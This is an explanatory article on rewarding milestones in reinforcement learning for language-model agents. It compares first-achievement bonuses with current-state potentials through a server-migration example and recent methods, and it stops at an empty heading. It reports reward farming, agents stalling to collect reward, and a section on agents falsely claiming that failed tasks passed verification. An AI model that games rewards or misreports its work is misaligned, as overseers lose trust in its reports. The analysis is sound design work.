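# Rewarding milestones once or by current state in tasks where progress can be undone

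## Milestones, rewards and the two ways of paying

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring procedure assigns numerical rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to earn higher rewards. On long tasks, designers often add rewards for intermediate results, called milestones, such as creating a file or starting a service. Many milestones can be undone, for example if the program later deletes the file or stops the service. Designers can give a bonus the first time the program reaches each milestone and ignore whether it is later lost. Alternatively, they can reward changes in a score of the current state, so that losing a milestone subtracts the reward given for reaching it. If no milestone is lost, both methods give the same rewards.

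### Agents, rewards and returns

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) lays out the standard vocabulary. The program in training is the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. An episode is one complete attempt, from a starting state to the end of the interaction. For an agent that manages servers, the state would include the files on each disk and the running processes, an action might be one typed command, and an episode would be one job.

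The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and about 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent gets a slightly higher return by earning it sooner. With γ = 1, every reward counts in full whenever it arrives, which works when episodes have a known, finite length.

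### Why a single reward at the end teaches slowly

The simplest reward for a long task is 1 for success and 0 for anything else. It matches what the designer wants, but Murphy calls such a reward sparse because almost every state and action earns zero, and the agent gets feedback only when it reaches the goal, which happens rarely. The reward also comes late. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that delay makes it hard to connect an outcome with the actions responsible for it. If an agent types forty commands and the job fails, a single zero does not identify which command caused the failure.

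Agents built on language models often run into this because their supervision on long tasks frequently comes only from final rewards (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *MileGPO*). Many developers train these agents with group-relative methods, which score each attempt at a task against other attempts at the same task. GRPO, a widely used version, samples a group of attempts (often about eight), subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and applies the resulting score to every action in the attempt.

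In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on ALFWorld, a text-based simulator of household chores such as heating or cleaning an object, rewarding it only for finished tasks. The trained agent succeeded on 76.7% of tasks whose shortest solution takes at most four steps, and on 53.5% of tasks that need more than seven. Throughout training, between 39% and 47% of attempts reached at least one milestone and then failed, and these received zero reward, the same as attempts that reached none.

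Wang and colleagues also looked at cases where the agent took the same action in the same state in different attempts. At the worst point in training, more than 40% of such actions had received a positive score in one attempt and a negative score in another, because of what happened later in each attempt. Their claim that failed attempts yield no learning signal is slightly too strong. It holds only when every attempt in the group fails, because then they all score exactly the average. If at least one attempt succeeds, the failed ones score below average, and GRPO makes all of their actions less likely, including the good early ones. In both cases, the algorithm gives no credit for partial progress.

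With milestone rewards, success on the long tasks rose from 53.5% to 92.9%. Wang and colleagues also started comparing attempts only with others that had reached the same milestone, so the increase is evidence for using milestones in some form, but not for choosing one reward rule over the other.

### Milestones and potentials

A milestone is an intermediate result of a task that a program can check. Wang and colleagues detect milestones from observable changes. In ALFWorld, they check whether the agent has picked up an object or finished heating it. In a simulated web shop, they check whether it has moved to a page nearer the target product. Qian and colleagues look for candidate milestones in successful attempts rather than starting from a fixed list, and give more weight to the candidates that the outcomes support.

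A milestone is either true or false at every moment, which is often what matters most in choosing how to reward it. For example, a service is either answering requests or not at any given time. A loss occurs when a milestone goes from true to false after the agent has reached it.

A payment for a milestone is a kind of shaping reward, meaning a reward that designers add to the task's own reward in order to guide learning. The agent trains on the sum of the two, while the designers, as Bahrpeyma describes the practice, still judge it by the task reward alone. The classic recipe for shaping rewards comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every state, and at each step pays

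F = γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

where "now" is the state before the action and "next" the state after it. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a topography laid over the states. The agent earns by climbing and pays for going downhill, and a walk that ends where it began brings no net gain. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that payments of this form leave the set of best policies unchanged (policy invariance), though for tasks that end, the result also depends on the potential assigned to the ending, the terminal potential. Their paper already gives methods for building potentials out of subgoals, which is close to what designers do with milestones today.

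If the potential stays at 2 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the formula gives a reward of 0.99 × 2 − 2 = −0.02, so an agent that maintains its progress without adding to it gets a small penalty at every step. With γ = 1, the reward equals the change in potential, so it is zero when the potential stays the same.

Φ has to be a function of the state, but the designer decides what the state includes. A current-state potential depends only on how the environment is now, so it falls when progress is lost. A history potential depends on what has happened so far in the episode, such as which milestones the agent has already reached. To use one, the designer adds a record of the episode to the state. Bahrpeyma points out that a history potential may appear to change during training when it is a fixed function over an enlarged state.

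### The two rules in symbols

We can write both rules using two counts. The ever-reached count N is the number of milestones that have been true at least once so far in the episode, and the held count H is the number that are true now. We assume a discount factor of γ = 1 and one point per milestone.

- **First-achievement bonus:** pay N(next) − N(now).
- **Current-state potential:** pay H(next) − H(now).

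N never falls, so the first-achievement bonus never subtracts from the agent's reward. H falls each time the agent loses a milestone, and the agent then loses the point it had earned. If the agent restores the milestone, H rises and the agent earns the point again, while N stays the same.

The word "first" in the bonus rule guards against reward farming, in which an agent collects the same reward repeatedly. *ELLA* (2021), a method that rewards agents for completing low-level instructions, caps the bonus for each instruction in each episode for this reason. *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning* (Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) expresses the held-count rule in planning terms. A state's score is the number of goals satisfied in it, and the reward for an action is the resulting change in score.

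A single reward function can combine one-time rewards with rewards that track the current state. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a survival game for testing agents that takes its mechanics from Minecraft. An agent receives +1 the first time in an episode that it unlocks each of 22 achievements, such as making a tool or defeating a monster. It also receives −0.1 for each health point it loses and +0.1 for each one it regenerates.

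The achievement part of the reward is a first-achievement bonus, which the agent keeps even if it dies a moment later. The health part behaves like a current-state potential equal to a tenth of the agent's health. An agent that starts with the maximum of nine health points and dies loses 0.9 in total, however often it was wounded and recovered along the way, so Hafner adds no separate penalty for dying. Because health can never lower the total by a full point, rounding the return up to a whole number gives the number of achievements unlocked. *CrafterDojo* (2025), a later set of research tools for the game, keeps the same reward.

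Crafter's designer decided in advance to treat achievements as things the agent has done and health as something it currently has. Many milestones are harder to classify this way.

### A server migration

Suppose an agent has to move a web service to a new machine. The designer defines three milestones: A, the service answers requests on the new machine; B, the data is there; and C, the new configuration is installed. The agent starts the service and copies the data. It cannot install the configuration while the service is running, so it shuts the service down, installs the configuration, and starts the service again.

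| Step | What the agent does | True after the step | N | H | First-achievement bonus pays | Current-state potential pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts the service | A | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | Copies the data | A, B | 2 | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | Shuts the service down | B | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Installs the configuration | B, C | 3 | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| 5 | Restarts the service | A, B, C | 3 | 3 | 0 | +1 |

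Shutdowns like the one at step 3 are normal in this kind of work. For example, the upgrade instructions for PostgreSQL, a database system, include the step "Stop both servers", meaning the old and new ones.

Both rules give a total reward of 3 over the five steps. Each reward is the change in the rule's count from one step to the next, so the rewards add up to the last count minus the first, and both counts start at 0 and end at 3. The rules differ only in timing. The current-state potential takes a point away at step 3 and gives it back at step 5, while the first-achievement bonus gives nothing at either step.

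If the episode stops at step 4, perhaps because the agent runs out of time or declares the job finished, the data and the configuration are in place but nobody can use the service. The first-achievement bonus has given a total reward of 3, the same as for a complete migration. The current-state potential has given 2, provided the training setup leaves the final potential unchanged.

With group-relative training, that difference would affect what the agent learns. Suppose the milestone payments are the only reward, and GRPO compares two attempts, one that ran to step 5 and one that stopped at step 4. With the first-achievement bonus, both attempts total 3, which equals the group average, so neither is reinforced over the other. With the current-state potential, the totals are 3 and 2, the average is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the complete migration gets an advantage of +1 and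 the abandoned one gets −1. A separate reward for finishing the migration would also distinguish the two attempts, under either milestone rule.

The comparison looks less one-sided with a third attempt, in which the agent stops after step 2 and never begins the installation. The current-state potential gives this agent a total of 2 for leaving the service running without the new configuration. An agent that stops at step 4, with the installation finished and the service down, gets the same total, although it only has to restart the service to complete the job. The first-achievement bonus gives 2 for stopping at step 2 and 3 for stopping at step 4. It credits the installation, but does so by continuing to count the service after it has gone down. The shutdown was necessary, but it also left users with nothing until somebody restarted the service. The choice between the two schemes therefore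 depends on whether the lost service should count between steps 3 and 5.

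## Paying once for each milestone

In the migration, the first-achievement bonus still counts the service after the agent shuts it down, because N depends on what has happened during the episode. Suppose only the data is on the new machine. N is 1 if the agent has only copied the data, and 2 if it also started the service and then stopped it. A potential has to be a function of the state, so N does not qualify unless the designer adds some history to the state.

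### The bonus as a change in potential

Let D be the set of milestones the agent has reached so far, and let the state be the pair (s, D), where s is the ordinary state of the environment. After each action, the training program updates the set:

D(next) = D(now) ∪ {milestones true in the next state}

Milestones enter D and never leave it. If the designer uses the size of D as the potential, the potential is the ever-reached count N. With γ = 1, the shaping formula then pays

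Φ(next) − Φ(now) = N(next) − N(now)

which is the number of milestones that have just become true for the first time. In the migration, neither the shutdown nor the restart adds anything to D, so neither earns anything. If some milestones are true before the agent acts, the designer should put them in D from the start. Otherwise the agent collects points for them on its first step, whatever it does.

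The same construction works for many other quantities that depend on history. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, consider any function of an episode's rewards, such as their maximum. They add enough history to the state to compute the function, and at each step they reward the agent with the change in the function's value. These new rewards add up to the function's final value, and the paper proves that the two have the same expected value under every policy. So if an agent has no other reward and γ = 1, the first-achievement bonus trains it to maximise the expected number of milestones it ever reaches, even if they are later undone.

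### One bit per milestone

*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) gives an example with a single milestone, p. The environment has two states, one where p is false and one where it is true, and the agent can move between them repeatedly. The agent should receive a reward only the first time p is true. Adding a bit that records whether p was true at any earlier step turns the two states into four. The agent starts in the state where p is false and has never been true, and it gets the reward when it enters the state where p is true for the first time. After that, it can only move between the other two states, which give no reward.

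A designer can also store this memory in a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks the episode and gives rewards when it moves between nodes. For one milestone it needs two nodes, "not yet reached" and "reached". The arrow from the first to the second gives a reward of 1, and no arrow leads back. If the designer added a backward arrow for when the milestone is undone, the agent could earn the reward again each time it restored the milestone.

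The migration needs three such machines running side by side, or one combined machine with eight nodes, one for each subset of {A, B, C}. Each added milestone doubles the number of nodes in the combined machine, so ten milestones need 1,024 nodes, although ten bits are enough to store the current node. If the milestones can only occur in a fixed order, the machine needs only eleven nodes, one for each number of milestones reached, from zero to ten.

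Temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, expresses the same rule in one line. Thiébaux and colleagues give a version that looks backwards:

g ∧ ¬⊖◇g

Here ◇g means that g has been true at some point up to now, and ⊖ moves the statement back one step. The whole formula is true when g holds now and had never held before. They also give a version that looks forwards, written here with "pay" in place of their symbol for a reward:

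¬p U (p ∧ pay)

This means that p stays false until a step at which p is true and the agent receives a reward. The "until" is weak, so p may also never become true. The software rewrites the formula after every step. While p is false, the formula stays the same. When p becomes true, only a reward can satisfy the formula, so the software gives one and the formula reduces to "true", which can never require another reward. The current formula serves as the one bit of memory.

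Small changes to the formula can change which steps are rewarded. With □ meaning "always from now on", the formula □(p → pay) rewards every step where p holds. The formula □(p → □pay) rewards every step from the first time p holds, even if p later stops holding.

### When the agent cannot see the record

The training program can always keep D, but the agent may not have access to it. An agent built on a language model usually works from a transcript of its earlier actions and their results, which normally contains the same information. For example, the phone-operating agent in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) receives a text history of its past actions along with the current screenshot. A transcript is less exact than D, because a command to start a service can return without an error even if the service crashes a second later.

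The record of reached milestones can be lost when a transcript outgrows the model's context window and the system cuts off the oldest part. Suppose the agent started a service early on, that part of the transcript is gone, and the agent now finds the service down. Restarting it earns a reward of 0. In another episode, the visible text is identical but the service was never up, so starting it earns 1. An algorithm that predicts future rewards from the visible text can at best learn the average of the two. Group-relative training makes no such prediction, but it can still give the same action in the same visible context different scores. The designer can avoid this by keeping a short list of reached milestones in the context. The list should also be there when people use the agent, because the agent may learn to rely on it.

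An agent can sometimes learn the best route without remembering which rewards it has already collected. Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Reward Formulation in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a small grid of gold mines, each of which gives a reward only once. The agent observes its position but not which mines it has emptied. Standard Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each observed state, still found the route with the highest total reward in all ten runs. That route runs straight along the bottom row and never visits a cell twice, so the agent doesn't need to know whether a mine is empty. The server migration is harder in this respect because the agent returns to conditions it has already been in.

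### What discounting changes

The bonus matches the shaping formula only when γ = 1. With a smaller γ, the formula gives γN(next) − N(now). The small penalty for an unchanged potential is then (1 − γ)N at every step without a new milestone, or 0.03 a step with three milestones reached and γ = 0.99. Over the five steps of the migration, the formula gives +0.99, +0.98, −0.02, +0.97 and −0.03, while the plain bonus gives +1, +1, 0, +1 and 0.

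These penalties cancel the effect of when the agent reaches a milestone. Suppose the agent reaches one milestone at step k of an episode with T steps, and the designer doesn't reset the potential to zero at the end. Discounted to the start of the episode, the reward for reaching the milestone is γᵏ and the later penalties add up to γᵏ − γᵀ, so the total is γᵀ for any k. The plain bonus has no such penalties, so discounting encourages the agent to reach milestones early, including easy ones that could wait.

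The charges reward delay if the designer computes them with γ = 0.99 and then adds up the rewards without discounting, as group-relative training on episode totals does. The migration then earns 2.89 instead of 3, but it would have earned 2.94 if the agent had reached its three milestones only at steps 3, 4 and 5. When the training algorithm uses undiscounted totals, the shaping formula should use γ = 1.

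### Three similar payments

Three other milestone rules are easy to confuse with the first-achievement bonus. The designer could reward increases in the best-so-far count M, reward each change of a milestone from false to true, or give a reward equal to the held count H at every step. On the migration, with γ = 1, the four rules give the following rewards.

| Step | True after the step | First-achievement bonus | Rise in M | Each time a milestone becomes true | Held count at every step |
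|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | A, B | +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| 3 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 4 | B, C | +1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| 5 | A, B, C | 0 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| Total | | 3 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

Rewarding a milestone each time it becomes true gives a second point for the restart at step 5. This allows reward farming, since ten extra restarts would earn more points than the whole migration.

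Giving an agent one point at every step for each milestone it currently holds rewards waiting. An agent that starts the service, copies the data and then does nothing for three steps earns 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9, the same as an agent that completes the migration. It would also have no reason to take the service down, since it would lose a point for every step of the outage.

Paying for rises in M is the closest of the three to the first-achievement bonus, because M never falls either. Over the migration, M goes 1, 2, 2, 2, 3. It stays at 2 in step 4 because the configuration has in effect replaced the service, so the agent still holds only two milestones. N counts the configuration immediately. M can never exceed N, and the two are equal only if the agent has at some moment held every milestone it has ever reached at once.

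The gap between N and M can become large when milestones replace one another. Suppose the milestones for an order are "being packed", "in transit" and "delivered", and only one can be true at a time. N rises to 3 while M stays at 1, so a designer who rewards rises in M gives the agent nothing after the first stage. Now suppose an agent starts the service, kills it to free memory, copies the data, deletes the data to free disk space and installs the configuration. N is again 3 and M is 1, but here M better describes what the agent has achieved.

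### Training for the best moment of an episode

Rewarding rises in M is a case of maximum-reward learning, in which the agent tries to maximise the highest score of an episode instead of the sum. Nägele and colleagues convert this goal into ordinary rewards by giving a reward of max(0, score − best so far). The agent needs to know its best score so far, and *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) shows why with an example. An agent has already scored 6 and must choose between two options. The first gives 12 or 0 and the second gives 9 or 7, each with equal chances. Since the agent keeps its 6, the first option has the higher expected maximum, 9 against 8. If the agent had scored nothing yet, the first option's expected maximum would be only 6, and the second option would be better.

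An earlier learning rule by Gottipati and colleagues leaves out this record. It compares the current score with the average future score, so it picks the safer option even when the agent already has 6. Veviurko and colleagues fix this by adding the best score so far to the state. When they discount, they also divide that score by γ at every step, so the later a new score comes, the higher it must be to count as an improvement.

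Veviurko and colleagues tested their method in a maze where an agent steers a ball to a goal over 1,000 steps. In one set of runs, the agent received rewards in certain cells along the shortest path, spaced one to four cells apart. The maximum-reward versions of two standard training algorithms learned to reach the goal at every spacing. The ordinary versions, which add up the reward at every step, tended to learn worse behaviour as the spacing grew. Agents of both kinds quickly learned to stay in a rewarded cell, but the ordinary ones needed more examples of better cells before they would leave. This is evidence against rewarding a good state at every step, but it does not compare M with N, because the agents never trained on a first-achievement bonus.

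Results from language-model training are more mixed. *Kevin* (2025) trains a model to write programs for graphics processors and improve them over several turns. It credits each turn with either the sum or the maximum of the discounted scores from that turn onwards. The sum with a discount factor of γ = 0.4 scaled best over eight turns, while the maximum did better with γ = 0.8 and fewer turns. Unlike an agent that has broken a server, an agent that writes programs can save its best version and submit that at the end.

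### How two recent methods pay milestones

BEACON, a milestone training method by Wang and colleagues, raised success on long household tasks. A detector checks each transition (the state before an action, the action and the state after it) for a newly completed milestone, and BEACON rewards the agent every time one is detected. Unless the state includes some history, the detector cannot distinguish a first pick-up from a second, and Wang and colleagues describe no rule for skipping repeats. As described, then, BEACON rewards the agent each time a milestone becomes true, even if the agent has completed it before.

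BEACON also rewards the actions that led up to each milestone. The action that completes the milestone receives the full reward, the action before it receives 0.95 of that, the one before that 0.95², and so on back to the previous milestone. In ALFWorld, the household simulator, the 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 91.4% of tasks with this scheme, 81.2% when only the completing action was rewarded, and 71.8% when all the actions received the same reward.

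Sharing a milestone's reward with earlier steps makes repeats more of a concern. Suppose the detector counts every pick-up as a milestone, and the agent picks up an apple, puts it down and picks it up again. Putting the apple down then earns 0.95 of a milestone reward, and the second pick-up earns a full one. BEACON compares each action's reward with the average reward per step among attempts that reached the same number of milestones. If the other attempts took ten steps to reach their second milestone, they average about 0.80 per step, so both wasted actions score above average.

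A separate part of the score counteracts this because it depends on whether the whole attempt succeeded. When Wang and colleagues removed it, success in ALFWorld fell from 91.4% to 23.4%. They explain that the remaining part can reinforce actions that reach milestones but lead to failure. They do not report how often agents repeated milestones, so it is unclear whether loops like the one with the apple contributed to the drop.

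In ADMIRE, a method by Zheng and colleagues, a language model reads a successful attempt at a phone task and writes an ordered list of milestones, which it revises when the agent finds a better route. During training, ADMIRE compares a text description of each action with the next milestone. If the two are similar enough, it gives the agent the similarity score as a reward and moves a pointer to the following milestone. The pointer, which is stored as a single number, prevents the agent from being rewarded twice for the same milestone. However, an agent that completes the third milestone before the second gets no reward for the third at the time.

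The last milestone is an exception. In the published algorithm, the pointer stays there after the agent completes it, so the agent can earn its reward repeatedly. If the last milestone is to tap "Save", every further tap can count as another match.

Each step of a failed attempt also earns a reward of k/K, where K is the number of milestones on the list and k is the number matched so far. This resembles the formula □(p → □pay), which keeps giving the reward after the milestone is first reached. ADMIRE compares individual steps instead of adding up rewards over an attempt, so an agent cannot build up a larger total by waiting. But later steps in a failed attempt still earn at least as much of this reward as earlier ones, whatever the agent does in them. Removing the k/K reward hurt performance more than any other reward change that Zheng and colleagues tested, which suggests that it helps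 agents learn from failures.

Repeatedly matching the final milestone can inflate this payment, because the algorithm increases k with every match. If an agent completed the first three of four milestones and then tapped "Save", the fourth, ten times, k would reach 13. Early in training, with the weights that Zheng and colleagues used, the last tap would earn more than an ordinary step in a successful attempt. However, they define k as the number of milestones achieved, which cannot exceed K, so the error may be only in the published algorithm and not in the software they ran.

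ADMIRE cannot detect when progress is undone, because it matches descriptions of actions and never checks the state of the phone. If an agent creates a contact and later deletes it, the pointer does not move back. Even so, a 7-billion-parameter agent trained with ADMIRE succeeded on 44.0% of the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld, which use real phone apps, compared with 39.7% for the same model trained only on final outcomes. The matching agreed with human labels on 81.3% of 500 test pairs.

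## Paying for the change in current state

To use a current-state potential, the training program has to check whether earlier progress still holds, which ADMIRE never does. After every action, the program tests each milestone against the environment, adds up the weights of those that hold, and gives the agent the change in the total as its reward.

Let wᵢ be the weight of milestone i, and let hᵢ be 1 if the milestone holds now and 0 if it doesn't. With γ = 1, the potential and the reward are

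Φ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

reward = Φ(next) − Φ(now)

If every weight is 1, Φ is the held count H. Suppose instead that the data in the server migration has a weight of 3 and the other milestones have a weight of 1. Copying the data earns 3, deleting it loses 3, and copying it again earns 3, so ten rounds of deleting and copying add nothing to the total. A single command that copies the data but overwrites a working configuration earns 3 − 1 = 2.

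An agent rewarded for the change in current state gets as much reward for copying the data again after accidentally deleting it as it did the first time. Under the first-achievement bonus, it gets no reward for the second copy.

### Why the reward has to be a difference

A designer who wants such cycles to earn nothing has little choice about the form of the reward. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, consider any reward F(x, y) that depends only on the progress score x before an action and the score y after it. They prove that if the reward adds up to zero over every cycle, it must be a difference h(y) − h(x) for some function h. The proof uses three cycles that start and end at a score of 0:

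- Staying at 0 earns nothing, so F(0, 0) = 0.
- Going from 0 to x and back earns nothing. Writing h(x) for F(0, x), this gives F(x, 0) = −h(x).
- Going from 0 to x, then to y, then back to 0 earns nothing. So h(x) + F(x, y) − h(y) = 0, and F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x).

Suppose a designer halves the penalty for losses because it seems too harsh. Losing a milestone now subtracts half a point and restoring it adds a full point, so the agent gains half a point each time it loses a milestone and restores it. The first-achievement bonus avoids this problem without penalizing losses because it also depends on the record of milestones already reached, which the theorem's F(x, y) does not include.

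### The cost of checking

The training program has to test every milestone after every action to compute a current-state potential, but with a first-achievement bonus it can stop testing a milestone once the agent has reached it. For ten milestones and 100 actions, the potential requires 1,000 tests. If the agent reaches one milestone every ten actions, the bonus requires 550.

The time needed to check the current state after every action depends on the test. Checking that a file exists takes almost no time, while running a large test suite after every command could take longer than the agent's own work. Calling a language model for every check is also expensive. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in simulated robot tasks by having a language model write the progress score once, as a short Python program.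 The program computes progress, Φ, from the simulator's current state, and the agent's reward is γΦ(next) − Φ(now) plus a bonus for success. Some earlier methods called a language model at every step to update the plan or check whether the robot had finished a subtask.

Grading files can also be quick. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, train agents on long computing tasks with software that takes a median of 0.3 seconds to grade a submission. A typical attempt by one commercial model took 12.4 minutes and 41 tool calls, so grading after every call, at 0.3 seconds each, would add about 12 seconds.

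A third option is to check the milestones after the attempt is over. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DARS, a method in which a language model reads the finished transcript once and marks where the agent reached, broke or repaired each milestone. A training step took 340–420 seconds with DARS and 270–400 without it. But the annotations can reflect only what the transcript contains. Reviewers found major errors in 15% of 54 annotations, a sample that deliberately included difficult cases.

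### Checking the environment instead of the agent's report

Agents' reports of what they have achieved are unreliable, although asking for one is the easiest way to check progress. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed attempts, 35 of which ended with a final report. In all 35 reports, the agent claimed that every requirement had passed verification. A reward based on these reports would have given all 35 failed attempts full marks.

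Such a report can describe a real action and still be wrong about its result. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes the problem as a gap between what an agent did and the broader outcome it claims. For example, an agent may truthfully report that it ran the command to start a service, and then conclude that the service works.

*Incident-Arena* (2026) tested this with a database fault that no agent could fix for good, because a hidden process brought it back about once a second. In 11 of 17 attempts, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault, but checks on the system itself failed all 11. Each false report followed a test that succeeded in the moment before the fault returned, so the agents were overconfident but had some evidence for their claims.

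A milestone check at that moment would also have passed. The agent would lose the reward at the next check under a current-state potential, but would keep it under a first-achievement bonus.

*StateAct* (2026) describes a checker that gets the original instructions and access to the machine, but none of the agent's messages or plans, and cannot edit the work. It inspects saved files and application data instead of relying on the screen, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent made. StateAct runs this checker when the agent tries to finish, but a current-state potential needs equally independent checks after every action.

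### Milestones that depend on other milestones

In the server migration, the service is of little use without its data and configuration. The designer can make both prerequisites of the service, so that the service counts only while all three milestones hold. The table below extends the migration by two steps, in which the agent deletes the data by mistake and then copies it again. Between these steps, the service still answers requests, but with empty pages. As before, A is the service, B is the data and C is the configuration, and each is worth one point.

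| Step | What the agent does | True after the step | Reward without prerequisites | Reward with prerequisites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts the service | A | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | Copies the data | A, B | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | Shuts the service down | B | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | Installs the configuration | B, C | +1 | +1 |
| 5 | Restarts the service | A, B, C | +1 | +1 |
| 6 | Deletes the data | A, C | −1 | −2 |
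| 7 | Copies the data again | A, B, C | +1 | +2 |
| Total | | | 3 | 3 |

Without prerequisites, an agent that deletes the data loses one point but keeps its point for a service that now serves empty pages. With prerequisites, it loses both points. Chen, Qin and colleagues show that, in general, an agent that undoes a milestone loses that milestone's weight plus the weights of all the milestones that were counting and depended on it, directly or indirectly. If ten finished milestones depend on one file, deleting the file removes the credit for those ten and for the file itself.

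Prerequisites also change the rewards in the first five steps. The shutdown at step 3 brings no penalty because the agent had not yet received any credit for the service. But an agent that gets no further than starting the service at step 1 receives no reward for it.

The reward for a waiting milestone goes to whichever action supplies the last missing prerequisite. At step 7, copying the data also earns a point for the service, although the agent did nothing to the service at that step.

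### How far a loss should spread

Removing all credit for dependent milestones may be too severe when the work would still be useful after a repair. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026), which deals with grading answers against lists of criteria, distinguishes weak prerequisites from strong ones. A dependent criterion can still earn partial credit if a weak prerequisite fails, but it should contribute little if a strong one fails.

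DARS uses a sliding scale. A milestone that is d links away from its nearest broken prerequisite keeps a fraction e^(−βd) of its credit, where the designer chooses β. Suppose there are four milestones worth 0.25 each. The first two are prerequisites of the third, and the third is a prerequisite of the fourth. If all four hold and the agent then breaks the first, the potential falls from 1 to

(1 + e^(−β) + e^(−2β)) / 4

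With β = 0, only the broken milestone loses its credit, and the potential is 0.75. With β = 1, the potential is about 0.38, and if the break removes all dependent credit, it is 0.25. The second milestone keeps its full credit in each case because it does not depend on the first. Repairing the first milestone restores full credit to the third and fourth, which brings the potential to 0.75. The agent regains the last 0.25 once the transcript also shows that the first milestone holds again. DARS reduces credit only when the agent has broken a prerequisite, not when it has yet to reach one, so starting the service first in the migration would still earn a point.

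Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared different strengths by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, the household simulator. The model's best success rate at each setting was 90.2% with β = 0, 94.3% with β = 0.5, 91.4% with β = 1, and 84.2% when a break removed all dependent credit. The smaller gaps could be chance, but the last result is about ten points below the best, possibly because a single annotation error can remove correct credit for many later milestones.

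Wrong prerequisites can be worse than none. In an online shopping task, a product's price and colour are separate requirements. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues replaced the real dependencies with a chain, making each requirement depend on the previous one, the success rate fell from 63.2% to 49.0%. A mistake early in the chain reduced the credit for later, unrelated requirements.

Most of the DARS experiments also cap each reward at 0.3 in either direction, which can give an agent a positive net reward for completing a cycle. With the four milestones and β = 1, breaking the first lowers the potential by 0.62, but the agent loses only 0.3. If it then repairs the milestone in one step and verifies it in the next, it receives 0.3 and 0.25, returning to its original state with a net reward of 0.25. The paper acknowledges that capped rewards need not cancel over a cycle, but does not report any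 agent exploiting this.

### Tev: grading the workspace after every turn

In Tev, a program generates the correct answer before it creates the task. For a retail database task, it first creates a complete, consistent set of customers, products and sales. It writes these to files, then corrupts the files in ways it records, such as by duplicating some rows and removing others. The agent has to build a clean database from the damaged files. Because the program can compare each intermediate result with the correct one, it can also grade unfinished work.

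The retail task has nine milestones, from readable output to a final summary. Hu and colleagues give each milestone a score between 0 and 1 instead of marking it true or false, and cap its credit at the lowest score among its prerequisites. For example, the links between tables depend on the sales tables and the tables that describe customers and products. If the links score 1, the descriptive tables 0.9 and the sales tables 0.4, the links get a credit of 0.4. If the agent then overwrites the sales tables with garbage, the credit for both those tables and the links drops to 0. The potential is the weighted average of the milestone credits.

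Before a task enters the collection, automatic tests check its potential. The potential must lie between 0 and 1 for partly correct work, rise to 1 along a reference solution, and fall when work is undone. Fourteen kinds of cheating, such as submitting empty files or copies of the input, must score 0. A history potential like the ever-reached count would fail the test for undone work because it never decreases.

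After each turn, the agent receives 0.25 (the paper's λ) times the change in potential, and it receives 1 more if its submission passes the final test. Tev keeps the terminal potential, so failed attempts earn reward for the progress that remains when they end. To score a turn, the training algorithm adds up the rewards from that turn onwards and subtracts the average of that sum at the same turn number in other attempts.

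Paying for the change in current state gives group-relative training different rewards to compare even when every attempt fails. Hu and colleagues collected 24 groups of eight attempts at versions of the retail task. All 192 attempts scored zero on the final test, but the potential varied within every group.

They also trained a 9-billion-parameter model with different rewards and tested it on 18 long computing and mathematics tasks, with five attempts at each.

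| Training reward | Mean score | Mean of best scores in five attempts | Tasks solved at least once | GPU-hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 | – |
| Final test only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1 | 16.7 |
| Final test and change in potential | 0.29 | 0.40 | 2 | 9.0 |
| Final test and current potential at every turn | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1 | 9.7 |

Training on the final test alone did not improve the mean score, while adding the change in potential raised it from 0.25 to 0.29. Grading every turn also took less compute overall, because the training software discards and replaces any group in which every attempt gets the same reward, and this happens often when only the final test counts.

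Rewarding the current potential at every turn produced the same mean score of 0.29, but the attempts were longer, and more of them ran out of context before the agent submitted anything. One would expect this when the reward is given repeatedly for work already done. However, this version also scored each turn only by its immediate reward, so the comparison changes two things at once. The results come from a single training seed, and the difference between one and two solved tasks is too small to mean much.

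### ViStep-RL: withdrawing credit when evidence fails

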